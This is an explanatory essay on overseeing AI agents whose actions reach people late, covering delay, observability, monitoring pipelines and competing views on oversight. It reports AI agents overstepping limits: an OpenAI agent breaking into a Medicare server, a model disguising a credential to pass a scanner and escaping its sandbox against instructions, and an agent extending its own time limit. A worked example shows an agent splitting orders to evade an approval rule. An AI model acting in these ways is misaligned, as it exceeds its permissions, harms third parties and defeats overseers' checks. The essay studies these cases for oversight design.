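# Oversight of AI agents deployed at a distance

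## What distance means for an overseer

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions toward a goal over many steps. It may search the web, run commands or edit files, choosing each step based on the last result. Its overseer is the person or organisation answerable for its conduct and able to correct it. Oversight is simplest when the overseer sees each action as it happens. Often, though, information about the agent's actions arrives late, is incomplete, comes in greater volume than anyone can read, or passes through other people and programs first. An overseer in that position is distant from the agent. Physical separation is one cause of distance, but a software agent in a nearby data centre can be just as hard to oversee as a machine on another planet.

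### From act to correction

In June 2026 the American company OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model internally, without the full safeguards of its public products. One of the model's tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. According to the company's account in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI meant the model to use published statistics. The model had trouble getting them and took actions that nobody had authorised.

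A mistake like this one goes through five stages: it happens, a log records it, the record reaches someone, that person reads it, and someone corrects the fault. The dates in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) trace the Medicare case through nearly all of these stages. They come from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament.

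Between about four and five in the morning of 19 June, Australian eastern time (still 18 June in the United States), the agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website. The site belongs to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the national health insurance scheme. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another health body. It had found a way to make the Medicare site's server carry out instructions through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back.

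OpenAI's systems must have recorded all this almost immediately, since the company later reconstructed the episode from stored runs. An agent's trace is the stored record of its steps, with its inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and results. Nobody on the Australian side noticed anything. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the investigation to examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

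The middle steps of the sequence then happened twice, because two organisations had something to correct. OpenAI first had to find the trace in its own records. It began looking only after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, which led OpenAI to search earlier runs for other victims. By 12 August its security team had written up the Medicare case. OpenAI could not repair a server in Australia, so on 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff found the message the next afternoon, during a daily check of the inbox. They started checking the claim after the weekend, on Monday 14 September, while repair work was under way, and confirmed the vulnerability on Tuesday.

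| Gap | Length | Where the time went |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in to OpenAI's internal write-up | up to 54 days | The trace lay in storage among billions of runs |
| Write-up to email | 29 days | OpenAI had the news and had not yet passed it on |
| Email to first reading at Services Australia | about 1.5 days | Staff swept the inbox once a day |
| First reading to confirmation | 4 days | A weekend, then technical checks |

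(The 84 days from act to notice in TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* come from pairing the American date of the break-in with the Australian date of the email.)

Almost none of the 88 days was travel time, since an email crosses the Pacific in seconds. The distance came from the gaps between one step and the next. There could also have been a gap at the very start, because a mistake that no log captures never reaches an overseer. The last gap is also a problem because the agent may have finished long before the correction arrives. By August there was presumably no run left to stop, but OpenAI could still correct the setting for later runs. It blocked live internet access in these research environments, served web pages from stored copies instead, and expanded its monitoring. The company claims that its current monitors would have detected the June activity and paged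 staff for urgent review. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it conceded that it should have handled its response better, which applies mostly to the 29 days.

### Four sources of distance

Delay is the most familiar source of distance. Part of it is link delay, the time a signal takes to travel one way between agent and overseer, which is minutes for a rover on Mars. Most of the rest is the review interval, the time between the overseer's reviews of the agent's reports. At Services Australia's tip-off inbox, that interval was a day.

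An overseer who relies on a narrow channel sees only part of what happened. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, point out that the provider of an online service knows only the agent outputs that concern its own service. A flight-booking site, for example, receives an order for a ticket but no information about what the agent read, tried or wrote elsewhere before placing it.

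An overseer with access to every record may still have too much to read. OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of logs for further incidents, and Zahn, in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, reports the company's estimate that one person would need around 66 million years to read that much plain text. (The estimate works out to roughly 240 words a minute, day and night.) This volume can delay notice of an incident. OpenAI agents also reached non-public bushfire data on a New South Wales government website in June, and Kitson (2026), in *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*, attributes the late notice of that incident to the amount of data OpenAI had to examine.

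Intermediaries are the people and programs that pass news along. The Prime Minister's office, Australia's AI Safety Institute and its national cyber security officials learned of the break-in nine days after OpenAI's email reached Services Australia.

An agent that responds in milliseconds can still be distant. Suppose a software agent performs one action every ten seconds around the clock, and its overseer reads its trace on Monday mornings. The link is effectively instantaneous, but if the agent goes wrong just after the overseer finishes reading, it will perform some 60,000 more actions before anybody looks. By then the age of information, meaning the time since the newest report the overseer holds was true, will have reached a week. It would be lower for an overseer on another planet who read every message on arrival.

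The example also suggests that distance depends on how fast the agent acts as well as how often the overseer reviews its work. Chan and colleagues warn that without a human in the loop, an agent may take several consequential actions in rapid succession before a human notices. An agent that acts once a day under weekly review takes seven actions between reviews, while one that acts every second under hourly review takes 3,600. For most purposes, the slow agent's overseer is closer, despite reviewing far less often.

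### Observability

Reading signals promptly helps only if they bear on what the overseer wants to know. Control engineers have an exact term for this, observability, which Rudolf Kálmán introduced for linear systems. A system's internal state is the set of quantities that determine what it does next, and its outputs are the quantities that sensors measure. The state is observable if one can recover it from the outputs.

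The smallest useful example is an object moving along a line at constant speed. Its state is two numbers, position $p$ and speed $v$. At each tick of the clock the next position is the present position plus the speed, and the speed stays as it was:

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + v_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t$$

An overseer with only a position sensor can work out both the position and the speed of an object moving at constant speed. If the sensor reads 10 and then 13 one tick later, the speed is 3 per tick. With only a speed sensor, the overseer can't determine the position, because the sensor would read 3 at every tick whether the object started at 10 or at 10,000, no matter how many readings it took.

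Engineers can settle the matter without collecting any readings. They write the rule of motion as a matrix $A$ and the sensor as a row $C$, and stack $C$ on top of $CA$ to form the observability matrix. Its top row shows how the first reading depends on position and speed, and its bottom row shows the same for the second reading:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad O_{\text{position}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad O_{\text{speed}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

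The rank of a matrix is the number of its rows that are independent. With the position sensor, the rank is 2, which equals the number of unknowns, so the state is observable. With the speed sensor, both rows are the same, so the rank is 1 and the position can never be determined.

An overseer of a language-model agent, meaning an agent in which a text-generating model chooses each step, also cannot make up for a missing signal by collecting more of the wrong one. An overseer who receives only final answers is like the engineer with the speed sensor. A correct figure for spending on skin medicines looks the same whether the agent copied it from a published table or took it from inside a server, but a log of tool calls shows which it did.

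The rest of the theory fits AI agents badly. In the example, the engineer could calculate speed from two positions only by knowing the rule of motion, that the next position is the current position plus speed. Nobody has such an equation for what a language model will do next. It is also hard to say where the agent's state ends. Much of what the agent carries from step to step is text, which a log can record word for word. But some of it may be in files the agent has left on other machines, or in sub-agents, which the agent starts to handle parts of the task. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there were no methods for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent.

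The rank test also assumes that the sensor works. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) describe the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings and added to the operators' confusion. They argue that an AI system that reports only that something has malfunctioned is easier to fix than one that gives a misleading explanation. Misleading explanations are a concern with language-model agents because part of the trace is text the agent wrote.

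The engineers' definition of observability also doesn't require anyone to read the trace. Judging by what OpenAI later reconstructed, the June trace held enough to work out most of what the agent had done on the Medicare server. That conduct was therefore observable in the engineers' sense, or close to it, throughout the weeks when nobody at the company knew about it. Observability limits what an overseer can learn from a trace, but how much the overseer does learn depends on who reads it and how soon.

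### Delegation, cost and decay

Economists call a similar difficulty among people the principal-agent problem. Their "agent" is a person or a firm, so "delegate" is the clearer word where AI agents are also discussed. The problem arises when a principal hands work to a delegate whose aims differ from the principal's and whose conduct the principal cannot fully see. Both conditions are necessary. A delegate who wanted exactly what the principal wanted might still make mistakes but would not need policing, and a principal who saw everything could reward or forbid each act directly. The usual remedies listed by Chan and colleagues include employers' supervision and periodic reviews of their staff, and the audits, company reports and powers of dismissal that shareholders rely on.

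The difference in aims need not be malicious. According to OpenAI, the agent explored the Medicare server "all still with the objective of trying to find the information". The company wanted a figure from public sources, but the agent pursued the figure without limiting itself to those sources.

Watching an agent closes some of the gap in knowledge, but it takes money, computation and human attention, and it slows work down. Together these make up the monitoring cost. Zahn reports that OpenAI's search of its old logs uses about 7,000 high-end AI chips and costs over half a million dollars a day. Automated monitors, software (often another AI model) that reads traces and raises alerts, do much of the reading. After a broad search, three rounds of AI review narrow down the results, and human investigators then look at each remaining case. By 26 September the company had notified over 100 organisations,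 though it stresses that a notice does not mean that anyone's system was compromised. The review will take months, according to The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. These figures are for searching a backlog, so they are a poor guide to the cost of reading traces as they come in.

What an overseer learns loses value in two ways, both called information decay. First, reports go out of date. In September OpenAI could describe what its agent had done to the server in June, but Services Australia still had to test whether the hole was open. Second, reports lose detail as people pass them on. OpenAI wrote in its email of 10 September that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, such as passwords and keys. Yet according to IT-Online's account of the company's later statement, credentials were among the things the model retrieved from Services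 Australia. OpenAI may have left this out of the email or found it in a later review, but a reader of the email alone could not have told which. An overseer can recover lost detail by going back to the trace, and OpenAI had offered to supply supporting evidence. The trace doesn't help when a report is out of date, so the overseer has to check again, and do so sooner.

There are four broad views on overseeing distant agents. The most pessimistic is that these agents act faster than their overseers can follow, and do more between checks than anyone can catch or undo. Others reply that overseers can watch software agents more closely than any employer watches people, because software can log every step. A third group, drawing on Mars rovers and robotaxis (driverless taxis), would leave the agent in control and have the overseer advise and check. A fourth looks to the old trading companies, whose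 directors could not watch their delegates overseas, and concludes that an overseer must choose such agents with care and bind them in advance. These views differ on four questions: how fast information goes out of date, what resources watching takes, whether records and reports show what agents did, and how far lessons from trading companies, firms, spacecraft and robotaxis apply to AI agents.

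## The view that distant agents outrun their overseers

An overseer can have a pause button, an approval prompt and a progress report and still have no real influence on what an agent does. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) call such oversight "nominal" because it looks like supervision but lacks the conditions the overseer needs to act. On the most pessimistic view, oversight of distant agents gradually becomes nominal as the agents get faster, more numerous and more reliable.

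The case for this view comes partly from research on how people use automated systems and partly from law, and no single work makes all of it. Most of these writers still want oversight but criticize its current form. Their works are not fully independent, because Samir Passi co-wrote two of the main ones and the legal scholar Noam Kolt wrote or co-wrote two others.

### Speed, volume and the point of delegating

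The argument begins with speed. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, put it bluntly: autonomous systems act faster than people react and often make decisions that people can't follow, so direct supervision becomes impossible. Whether that is right depends on how long a mistake stays correctable. Suppose its effects become irreversible after a time $H$. The report of it waits for a time $w$ before the overseer reads it, the overseer takes a time $h$ to understand it and decide, and the report and the correction each spend the link delay $d$ in transit. The correction arrives in time only if

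$$w + 2d + h < H$$

For a software agent in a nearby data centre, $d$ is almost zero, and an overseer can reduce $w$ by looking more often. Reducing $h$ is harder, because people take minutes or hours to work out what a long chain of actions did. If an agent deletes the only copy of a file, $H$ is practically zero, so no later correction can work, however near the overseer is.

The more output agents produce, the longer $h$ becomes. Passi and Singh describe a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it a trivia question about which two cities where US presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words that would take about half an hour to read. An organisation can also start more copies of an agent far more easily than it can find more people to read their logs.

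An overseer could insist on approving every step, but this removes much of the reason for using an agent. Kolt quotes the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price on the "basic tautological challenge" of having humans monitor systems meant to outperform humans. But this objection to close oversight is weaker than it sounds. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, cites a survey in which 68% of deployers typically allowed their agents no more than ten steps before a person intervened. Those organisations evidently still found the agents worth using. The pessimist has to add that competition will push deployers to allow more steps between interventions, which is plausible but still a forecast.

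Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, is also the source of the figure that commentators most often cite to show that the stakes are rising. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, write that the share of "action" tools rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. Action tools let an agent change something, such as by editing a file or sending a payment, while other tools only read or analyse. Stein collected 177,436 tools published for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that connects agents to outside programs and data. A language model sorted the tools into action, perception and reasoning, and human checkers agreed with its sorting 81% of the time.

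The 65% is action tools' share of estimated use, but they made up only 36% of the tools that developers had published. Stein estimated use from downloads, which were available for about a fifth of the servers that offer the tools. Downloads count installations, not how often agents called the tools, and Stein cautions that the data may mostly reflect what developers were trying out. The series also begins in the month of the protocol's release, when there was little to download. The figure is decent evidence that developers increasingly equip agents to act, but it doesn't measure how well anyone oversees those agents.

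### Failures that look like success

Speed and volume would matter less if failures were easy to notice. Passi and Singh explain why they often aren't, using what they call the goal-plan-execution gap. A user states a goal, a language model turns it into a plan, and software carries out the plan with whatever tools it has. The model may misread the goal or make a wrong assumption, and the agent may lose track of a constraint or take a shortcut while carrying out the plan. In 2024, Sakana AI tested an agent that ran scientific experiments under a time limit. When experiments overran, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster, as it should have.

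Passi and Singh's best example comes from a computational biology laboratory that they observed. Researchers gave an agent data on the movements of fruit flies and asked it to compare the flies' speed when a small light was on and when it was off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the group. The agent instead used one fly's data to stand in for all the others. By chance that fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted error and the researchers at first counted the run as a success. They found the fault only when they reviewed how the agent had reached the number.

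An overseer who checked only the answers would have passed this run, and would have kept passing runs like it until the data came from a less typical fly. Checking the procedure takes longer and requires someone who knows how to handle fly data.

### How oversight wears out the overseer

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less its operator practises the work and follows the situation, so the operator is least ready on the rare occasions when they have to step in. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to AI agents and conclude that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them.

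They argue that agents are so flexible that nobody can list in advance everything one might do, so tests before release can't replace judgement while the agent runs. That judgement usually falls to the user, who is also trying to get work done. To judge each request for approval, the user must understand the step as an expert would, remember the plan so far and guess what could go wrong. Because the requests are frequent and mostly harmless, users start approving them without reading closely, a habit known as approval fatigue. Over time, users also lose, or never acquire, the skill to spot a bad step.

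The paper also describes a feedback loop. Developers train and evaluate models partly on signs of user approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which make later users even less careful.

The evidence for this view is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues present no experiment of their own, and much of the evidence they gather concerns older automation or chatbots. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is very different from supervising an agent. The most relevant evidence comes from experienced developers overseeing coding agents, who assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. The feedback loop is a hypothesis, which Mitchell and colleagues label "potential".

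Most of these findings also concern overseers who sit at the screen while the agent works. An overseer who reads a trace once a week doesn't face a stream of approval prompts, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend reviewing related actions in batches. Loss of skill seems the more serious problem for a distant overseer, who may go months without doing the agent's work or watching anyone do it.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people's habits to keep up. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but say that an explanation still has to be read attentively, and can mislead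 even an attentive reader. They add that a better interface can't by itself fully solve approval fatigue in long sessions, or a mismatch between a user's abilities and the way the system works.

The third objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what people intend. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated alignment that good, and that laws and company safety frameworks require oversight now. They also doubt that a perfect agent is possible, because users want conflicting things and an agent flexible enough to serve them all will sometimes fail. The human ratings used in training come from the same tired people and reward agreeable, confident output.

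This answers the claim that oversight can stop, but not the more modest claim that better agents could do less harm even under worse oversight. Passi and Singh observe that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee, because people grow complacent. Suppose an agent fails in 10 of every 1,000 tasks and its overseer misses a fifth of the failures, so 2 go unnoticed. If a better agent fails only once in 1,000 tasks, just 1 failure goes unnoticed even if its complacent overseer misses everything. The strongest objection is that people give a better agent more to do. With ten times as many tasks, 10 failures would go unnoticed instead of 2, and those tasks may also matter more.

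### Incentives, penalties and stop buttons

An employer who can't watch a delegate has other means of control. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) doubts that any of the three usual kinds would work on software.

Incentives work on people because people want things for themselves. A share of the profits gives a manager a reason to serve the shareholders, but an AI agent has no evident use for money. A developer might give an agent some self-interest so that it responds to rewards, but this would create the conflict of interest that the rewards were supposed to resolve. Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong problem. An agent that gives customers false information about a company's policies may lack the ability to answer correctly, which a bonus wouldn't fix.

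Monitoring is difficult because of the speed and volume already described, and because the agents' work can be hard to judge. If an agent runs an online shop, it may take months to tell whether a decision to cut prices was foolish or shrewd. Kolt calls using other AI systems to monitor the agents "promising—though potentially perilous", because these systems may have the same weaknesses as the agents and people may come to rely on them too much. Monitoring also only identifies misconduct, so some other measure is needed to stop it.

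Enforcement against human delegates relies on dismissal, fines, prison and disgrace. Kolt argues that fines and prison would not deter an agent that values neither money nor freedom. Switching the agent off may be costly if a business depends on it, and an agent that is capable enough might resist.

Kolt is persuasive about punishment, but an overseer of software has a power that employers lack. Although OpenAI couldn't fine the agent that broke into the Medicare site, it could cut later runs off from the live internet. Incentives and penalties can still influence the companies that build and deploy agents, and Kolt's own proposals include liability.

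The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can halt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure, although lawmakers have delayed the high-risk duties until December 2027 and August 2028. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that such emergency controls will work on agents. A kill switch shuts a system down when specified events occur, so somebody must have foreseen those events. A rollback returns a system to an earlier safe state, so that state must exist and be reachable, and a rollback cannot undo, for example, a payment that the recipient has already spent.

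Their opening example shows how hard it is to choose the trigger. Anthropic had its AI model Claude run an office vending machine for a month. Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and at one point proposed to deliver products in person. The shop lost money through a series of small bad decisions. A switch set to trip at a large loss might never have tripped, while one set to trip at any sale below cost would also have stopped ordinary promotions.

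### An overseer 4.2 light-years away

The extreme case is a probe at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, 4.2 light-years away. Even if the overseer reads every report as it arrives and decides instantly, so that $w$ and $h$ are zero, a correction reaches the probe 8.4 years after the act. That might still help with a slow fault, such as an instrument drifting out of adjustment over decades, but it is too late for anything the probe must settle within hours or months.

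Designers of interstellar missions therefore plan for correction to happen on board. The British Interplanetary Society's Project Daedalus, a 1970s study, planned an uncrewed flight past Barnard's Star, about six light-years away, at 12% of the speed of light. At that speed the craft would cover the distance from the Earth to the Sun in about 70 minutes, so the encounter would end long before news of its start reached Earth. The designers gave the ship mobile repair robots called wardens and had its own computers run the flight.

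In *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018), Andreas Hein and Stephen Baxter classify probes by how much they would have to decide for themselves. An "Explorer" carries out a science programme that people defined before launch, in a star system whose main features are already known. A "Philosopher" devises its own programme in an unexplored system, within limits such as protecting any life there. Overseers influence both kinds of probe almost entirely through decisions made before departure.

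How much of this applies to software depends on how the overseer's lag is measured. A probe at Proxima Centauri that acted once an hour would take about 74,000 actions between its overseer sending a question and receiving the answer. A software agent that acts every ten seconds and has its trace read once a week takes about 60,000 actions between readings, so by number of actions the two overseers are about equally far behind. But the software agent's overseer can reduce the lag by reading the trace more often, while the probe's overseer can't because the distance to the star sets the minimum delay.

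### Does the argument count against all oversight?

The main reply to the pessimists is that they have shown only that people can't read and approve every step. Automated monitors can read as fast as agents write, and people can focus on the cases that matter.

The reply does well on speed and volume. Srikumar and Nguyen believe that adequate monitoring at scale doesn't yet exist, but they report that Anthropic cut the extra computation for one set of safety filters from 23% to about 1%. Anthropic ran a light check on everything and a more intensive analysis only on what the light check flagged. Those filters look for policy violations in a model's output, which is probably easier than judging a long series of actions.

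It only partly solves the problem of vigilance, because someone still has to decide the flagged cases. In computer security, where this arrangement is routine, Srikumar and Nguyen report that analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of staff experience burnout. Bainbridge's irony also applies, since the cases that reach a person are the ones that need the most skill. But some remedies don't depend on anyone feeling alert. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the overseer catches. An overseer who catches 12 of 20 is missing about 40% of similar errors, and the employer can order a break or retraining.

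The fly laboratory offers a test of whether people can oversee an agent without reading its steps. In another task, an agent had to label each moment of a fly's walk according to whether a leg was planted or swinging. The lead researcher, Ryo, plots the positions of the left and right front legs. These alternate in a walking fly, so if the two lines don't alternate, something has gone wrong. The plot takes seconds to read, but it can't reveal another mistake Ryo described. If an agent moves data between a programming language that counts from zero and another that counts from one, without adjusting for the difference, every label shifts by a single video frame and the lines still alternate. Selective checks can catch many errors, but only the kinds that somebody thought to check for.

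Automated monitors might notice the rest, though the vending machine trial gives some reason for caution. When Anthropic repeated the trial in its own offices with improved models and better oversight tools, including a second AI agent as "CEO", results improved substantially. The same system did much worse outside the company, at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. This was only one shop, so it can't settle how good AI supervisors are.

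The reply is weakest where $H$ is close to zero, because a monitor that reports a deletion even a second later is too late. In those cases, the check has to come before the act. This takes less foresight than a kill switch, because an overseer can require approval for every payment or deletion without predicting which will be a mistake. It works best when each tool does one thing. Stein finds that the growth in action tools comes largely from general-purpose ones, which let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. A mouse click made through such a tool may open a menu or send a payment, and applying a rule about payments requires determining which it will do before the click goes through.

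## The view that software agents can be watched more closely than people

The program that carries out a software agent's actions can record every one of them. Even for an ambiguous mouse click, it can store the time, the pointer's position and a picture of the screen before and after. Employers have never had a comparable record of a human delegate's work. A manager can read a clerk's letters and listen to some of the calls, but learns about most of the clerk's day only by asking the clerk.

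On this view, the record of an agent's actions largely makes up for distance because overseers can easily copy and search it. Several monitors can read the same trace at once, each looking for something different. An overseer who finds one fault can search every stored run for others like it, as OpenAI did after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

An overseer can put an agent back into a past situation, which an employer can't do with a person. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes doing this with recorded agent sessions. A model resumes a session at a chosen point, and a separate language model simulates the outside tools, basing its responses on the recorded ones and a snapshot of the files. The company can then see what a newer model would do where an older one went wrong. The simulation isn't exact, though, and inconsistent tool responses can reveal to the model that the situation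 is artificial, which may change its behavior.

Most people use an agent through a deployer, the company that runs it for users. Everything the agent receives and produces passes through the deployer's systems, so the records of its activity are very complete. Chan and colleagues think this may make agents easier to monitor than people.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Chan and colleagues examine three ways of using the deployer's position. One is an agent identifier, a label showing that an AI agent is involved in an interaction and, in stricter versions, which agent it is. The deployer attaches it to what the agent sends out, for example as a watermark on an image or an extra line in the technical information sent with a website request. The website, bank or person receiving the output can then read it. An identifier can also point to an "agent card" that lists the underlying model's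 test results, the tools this particular copy may use, its goal, and the people answerable for it. A service could turn away agents that don't meet its security standards. A regulator investigating a scam could match the identifier on the payments to a card and ask the deployer to shut the agent down.

Identifiers would help most with the distance between organisations. If the requests that reached the Medicare site in June had carried identifiers, Services Australia could have contacted OpenAI that day instead of hearing from the company twelve weeks later, provided somebody there had noticed the requests in the server's log.

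In real-time monitoring, software checks an agent's activity as it happens and flags or blocks whatever breaks the rules. Deployers and tool providers can both do this without keeping the data, just as a messaging app can delete a harmful message without storing the conversation. Once the software flags something, the deployer can pause the agent until its user confirms the action. Monitoring can also cover groups of agents. A single shopping agent raising a price is not unusual, but twenty supposedly competing agents raising their prices together may be colluding.

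As Chan and colleagues concede, real-time monitoring can catch only problems that are recognisable at the time. It suits clear rules, such as spending caps and bans on certain tools. To find problems that become apparent later, an overseer needs activity logs, which keep all or part of an agent's trace and may also record changes to its memory. Investigators may want logs from both the deployer, which show how a tool affected the agent, and the tool provider, which show what the agent did to the tool. An agent that hires staff for years could also discriminate in a way that no single decision reveals. Detecting this might require keeping the logs long after the agent is no longer in use and combining them with those of a later agent that inherited its memory.

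The obvious objection is privacy, because as people hand more of their affairs to agents, records of the agents' activity reveal more about the people using them. Business customers in particular want assurances, and some deployers offer them services that store no inputs or outputs, or delete them quickly. When Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024, Google's version kept logs for 72 hours. If OpenAI had applied such a rule to its own research runs, the trace of the Medicare break-in would have been deleted before anyone looked for it.

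Chan and colleagues suggest collecting more data where the risk is greater and restricting who can see it. Most parties would get only summary statistics, and investigators would have to show a compelling need before they saw records that identify a user. This seems reasonable, but it would also restrict searching every stored run for a newly discovered fault, which is part of what makes software easy to watch.

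### Agents that no deployer runs

People can also download a model and run an agent on their own or rented machines, or assemble an agent from several firms' systems. In either case, there may be no deployer to attach an identifier or keep a log. Someone who wanted to avoid attention would have good reason to do this.

Chan and colleagues consider how other companies could help oversee agents. Running many agents takes a lot of computing power, so a company that rents it out could notice large deployments and ask the customer to prove that the agents are monitored. Banks and other services could accept only agents with identifiers from deployers they trust. An agent could avoid this check by using the bank's ordinary website as a person would, and the growth in browser-operating tools that Stein found makes this easier. The bank could demand proof that the customer is human, but an agent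 might forge or steal the documents.

These measures would also give a few companies a great deal of power. A handful of firms dominate the market for rented computing, so Chan and colleagues warn that monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. If useful services admitted only agents from certified deployers, people would be under pressure to use those deployers, even if their logging was intrusive or their agents handled less common languages badly. The paper therefore discusses milder options. Standards could be voluntary, with free certificates like those the non-profit Let's Encrypt issues to websites. The requirement could apply only to dangerous tools, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens, and courts could be more lenient with users who comply. Chan and colleagues don't recommend adopting any of their measures immediately.

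Even the strict version would miss someone who runs a few agents at home and sends them to ordinary websites. The case for close watching therefore applies mainly to agents that deployers run. Chan and colleagues expected these to account for a substantial fraction of agent activity, because the most capable models were available only through deployers. That fraction could shrink as downloadable models improve.

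### From trace to pause

When an agent has a deployer, oversight is usually a pipeline from the agent's trace to a person's decision. Suppose a company's purchasing agent may place orders of up to £500 and needs a manager's approval for anything larger. On Tuesday an employee asks the agent to replace a broken server by Friday.

As the agent works, the software around it stores each operation as a span, which records the operation's start and end times, its inputs and results, and a reference to the operation that started it. A program can use these references to reconstruct the order of the work, even if several sub-agents shared it. Within a span, an event marks something that happened at a single moment, such as the purchasing system putting an order on hold.

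An automated monitor then scores the trace, in this example by estimating from 0 to 100 how likely it is that the agent is getting round a limit. The scores below are invented. The third column gives the score for each step on its own, and the fourth gives the score when the monitor also reads everything before that step.

| Step | What the agent does | Alone | With earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|
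| 1 | Reads the request and the spending rule | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Finds a suitable server for £1,290 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Orders it; the purchasing system holds the order for approval | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | Checks the manager's calendar and finds her away until Monday | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | Asks the supplier whether it sells the server in parts | 1 | 30 |
| 6 | Orders the case and power supply for £410 | 2 | 55 |
| 7 | Orders the main board and processor for £460 | 2 | 90 |
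| 8 | Orders the memory and disks for £420 | 2 | 97 |
| 9 | Books a technician to assemble the parts on Thursday | 0 | 97 |
| 10 | Tells the employee that the server will be ready by Friday | 0 | 97 |

Each completed order is within the limit, and the final message is true, so a monitor that looked at one step at a time would pass all ten. To find the fault, it would have to compare the held order with the three smaller ones, which add up to the same £1,290. The company could write a rule that adds up each day's orders from one supplier, but somebody would have to think of it first, and the agent could then split the parts between two suppliers. A monitor that reads the whole sequence can look for evasion in general, but it still has to wait for enough evidence, because at step 6 the agent might just be buying parts for a repair.

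If the monitor is set to raise an alert at 80, it does so after step 7. The alert joins a queue, which the software ranks by how likely and how serious each problem is. A few hundred pounds of unapproved spending would probably rank below a weaker sign that another agent had broken into a server. A person then opens the trace, sees the hold at step 3 and decides what to do. The software can pause the agent by no longer passing on its tool calls. Staff can withdraw its access by cancelling the credentials it uses for purchases, which also stops any sub-agent that uses the same credentials.

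If all this happens before step 8, the agent has placed two orders, worth £870, which staff have to cancel. If the monitor runs only after the agent has finished, staff have to cancel three orders and a technician. They can do so in either case if the supplier accepts cancellations for a day and somebody checks the queue on Tuesday. But if nobody checks until the manager returns on Monday, the alert comes too late, however accurate the monitor was.

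### What developers have put into practice

During 2026, OpenAI's published oversight systems moved from reviewing single actions towards reviewing sequences of them. In April, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) described a reviewer for Codex, the company's coding agent. Codex does most of its work in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what it can reach. When it asks to act outside the sandbox, a separate agent approves or denies the request in place of the user. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

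A user who would have faced 720 prompts therefore faced three, which greatly reduces approval fatigue. Trębacz and colleagues claim only that the reviewer catches "many" of the actions that people would want stopped. The reviewer also judges each action separately, so a fault spread over several acceptable actions is harder for it to catch.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work unattended for very long periods. On one task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions from the server that evaluated them. When a scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt, the model disguised the credential to get past it. The model explained this openly in its comments to the user and in its written reasoning. Each step could look acceptable on its own, but anyone who read the whole sequence would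 have understood its purpose.

In another case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on called for results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted to GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting submissions cite it. The time $H$ in which a correction could have worked was very short.

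OpenAI paused access to the model. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and built a monitor that reads the whole session so far and can pause the session and alert the user. It tested these safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, without giving numbers, and that everything they missed was of low severity. At least one of the missed cases was mild partly by luck, because the model's command to end every process it was allowed to end on its machine timed out before it took effect.

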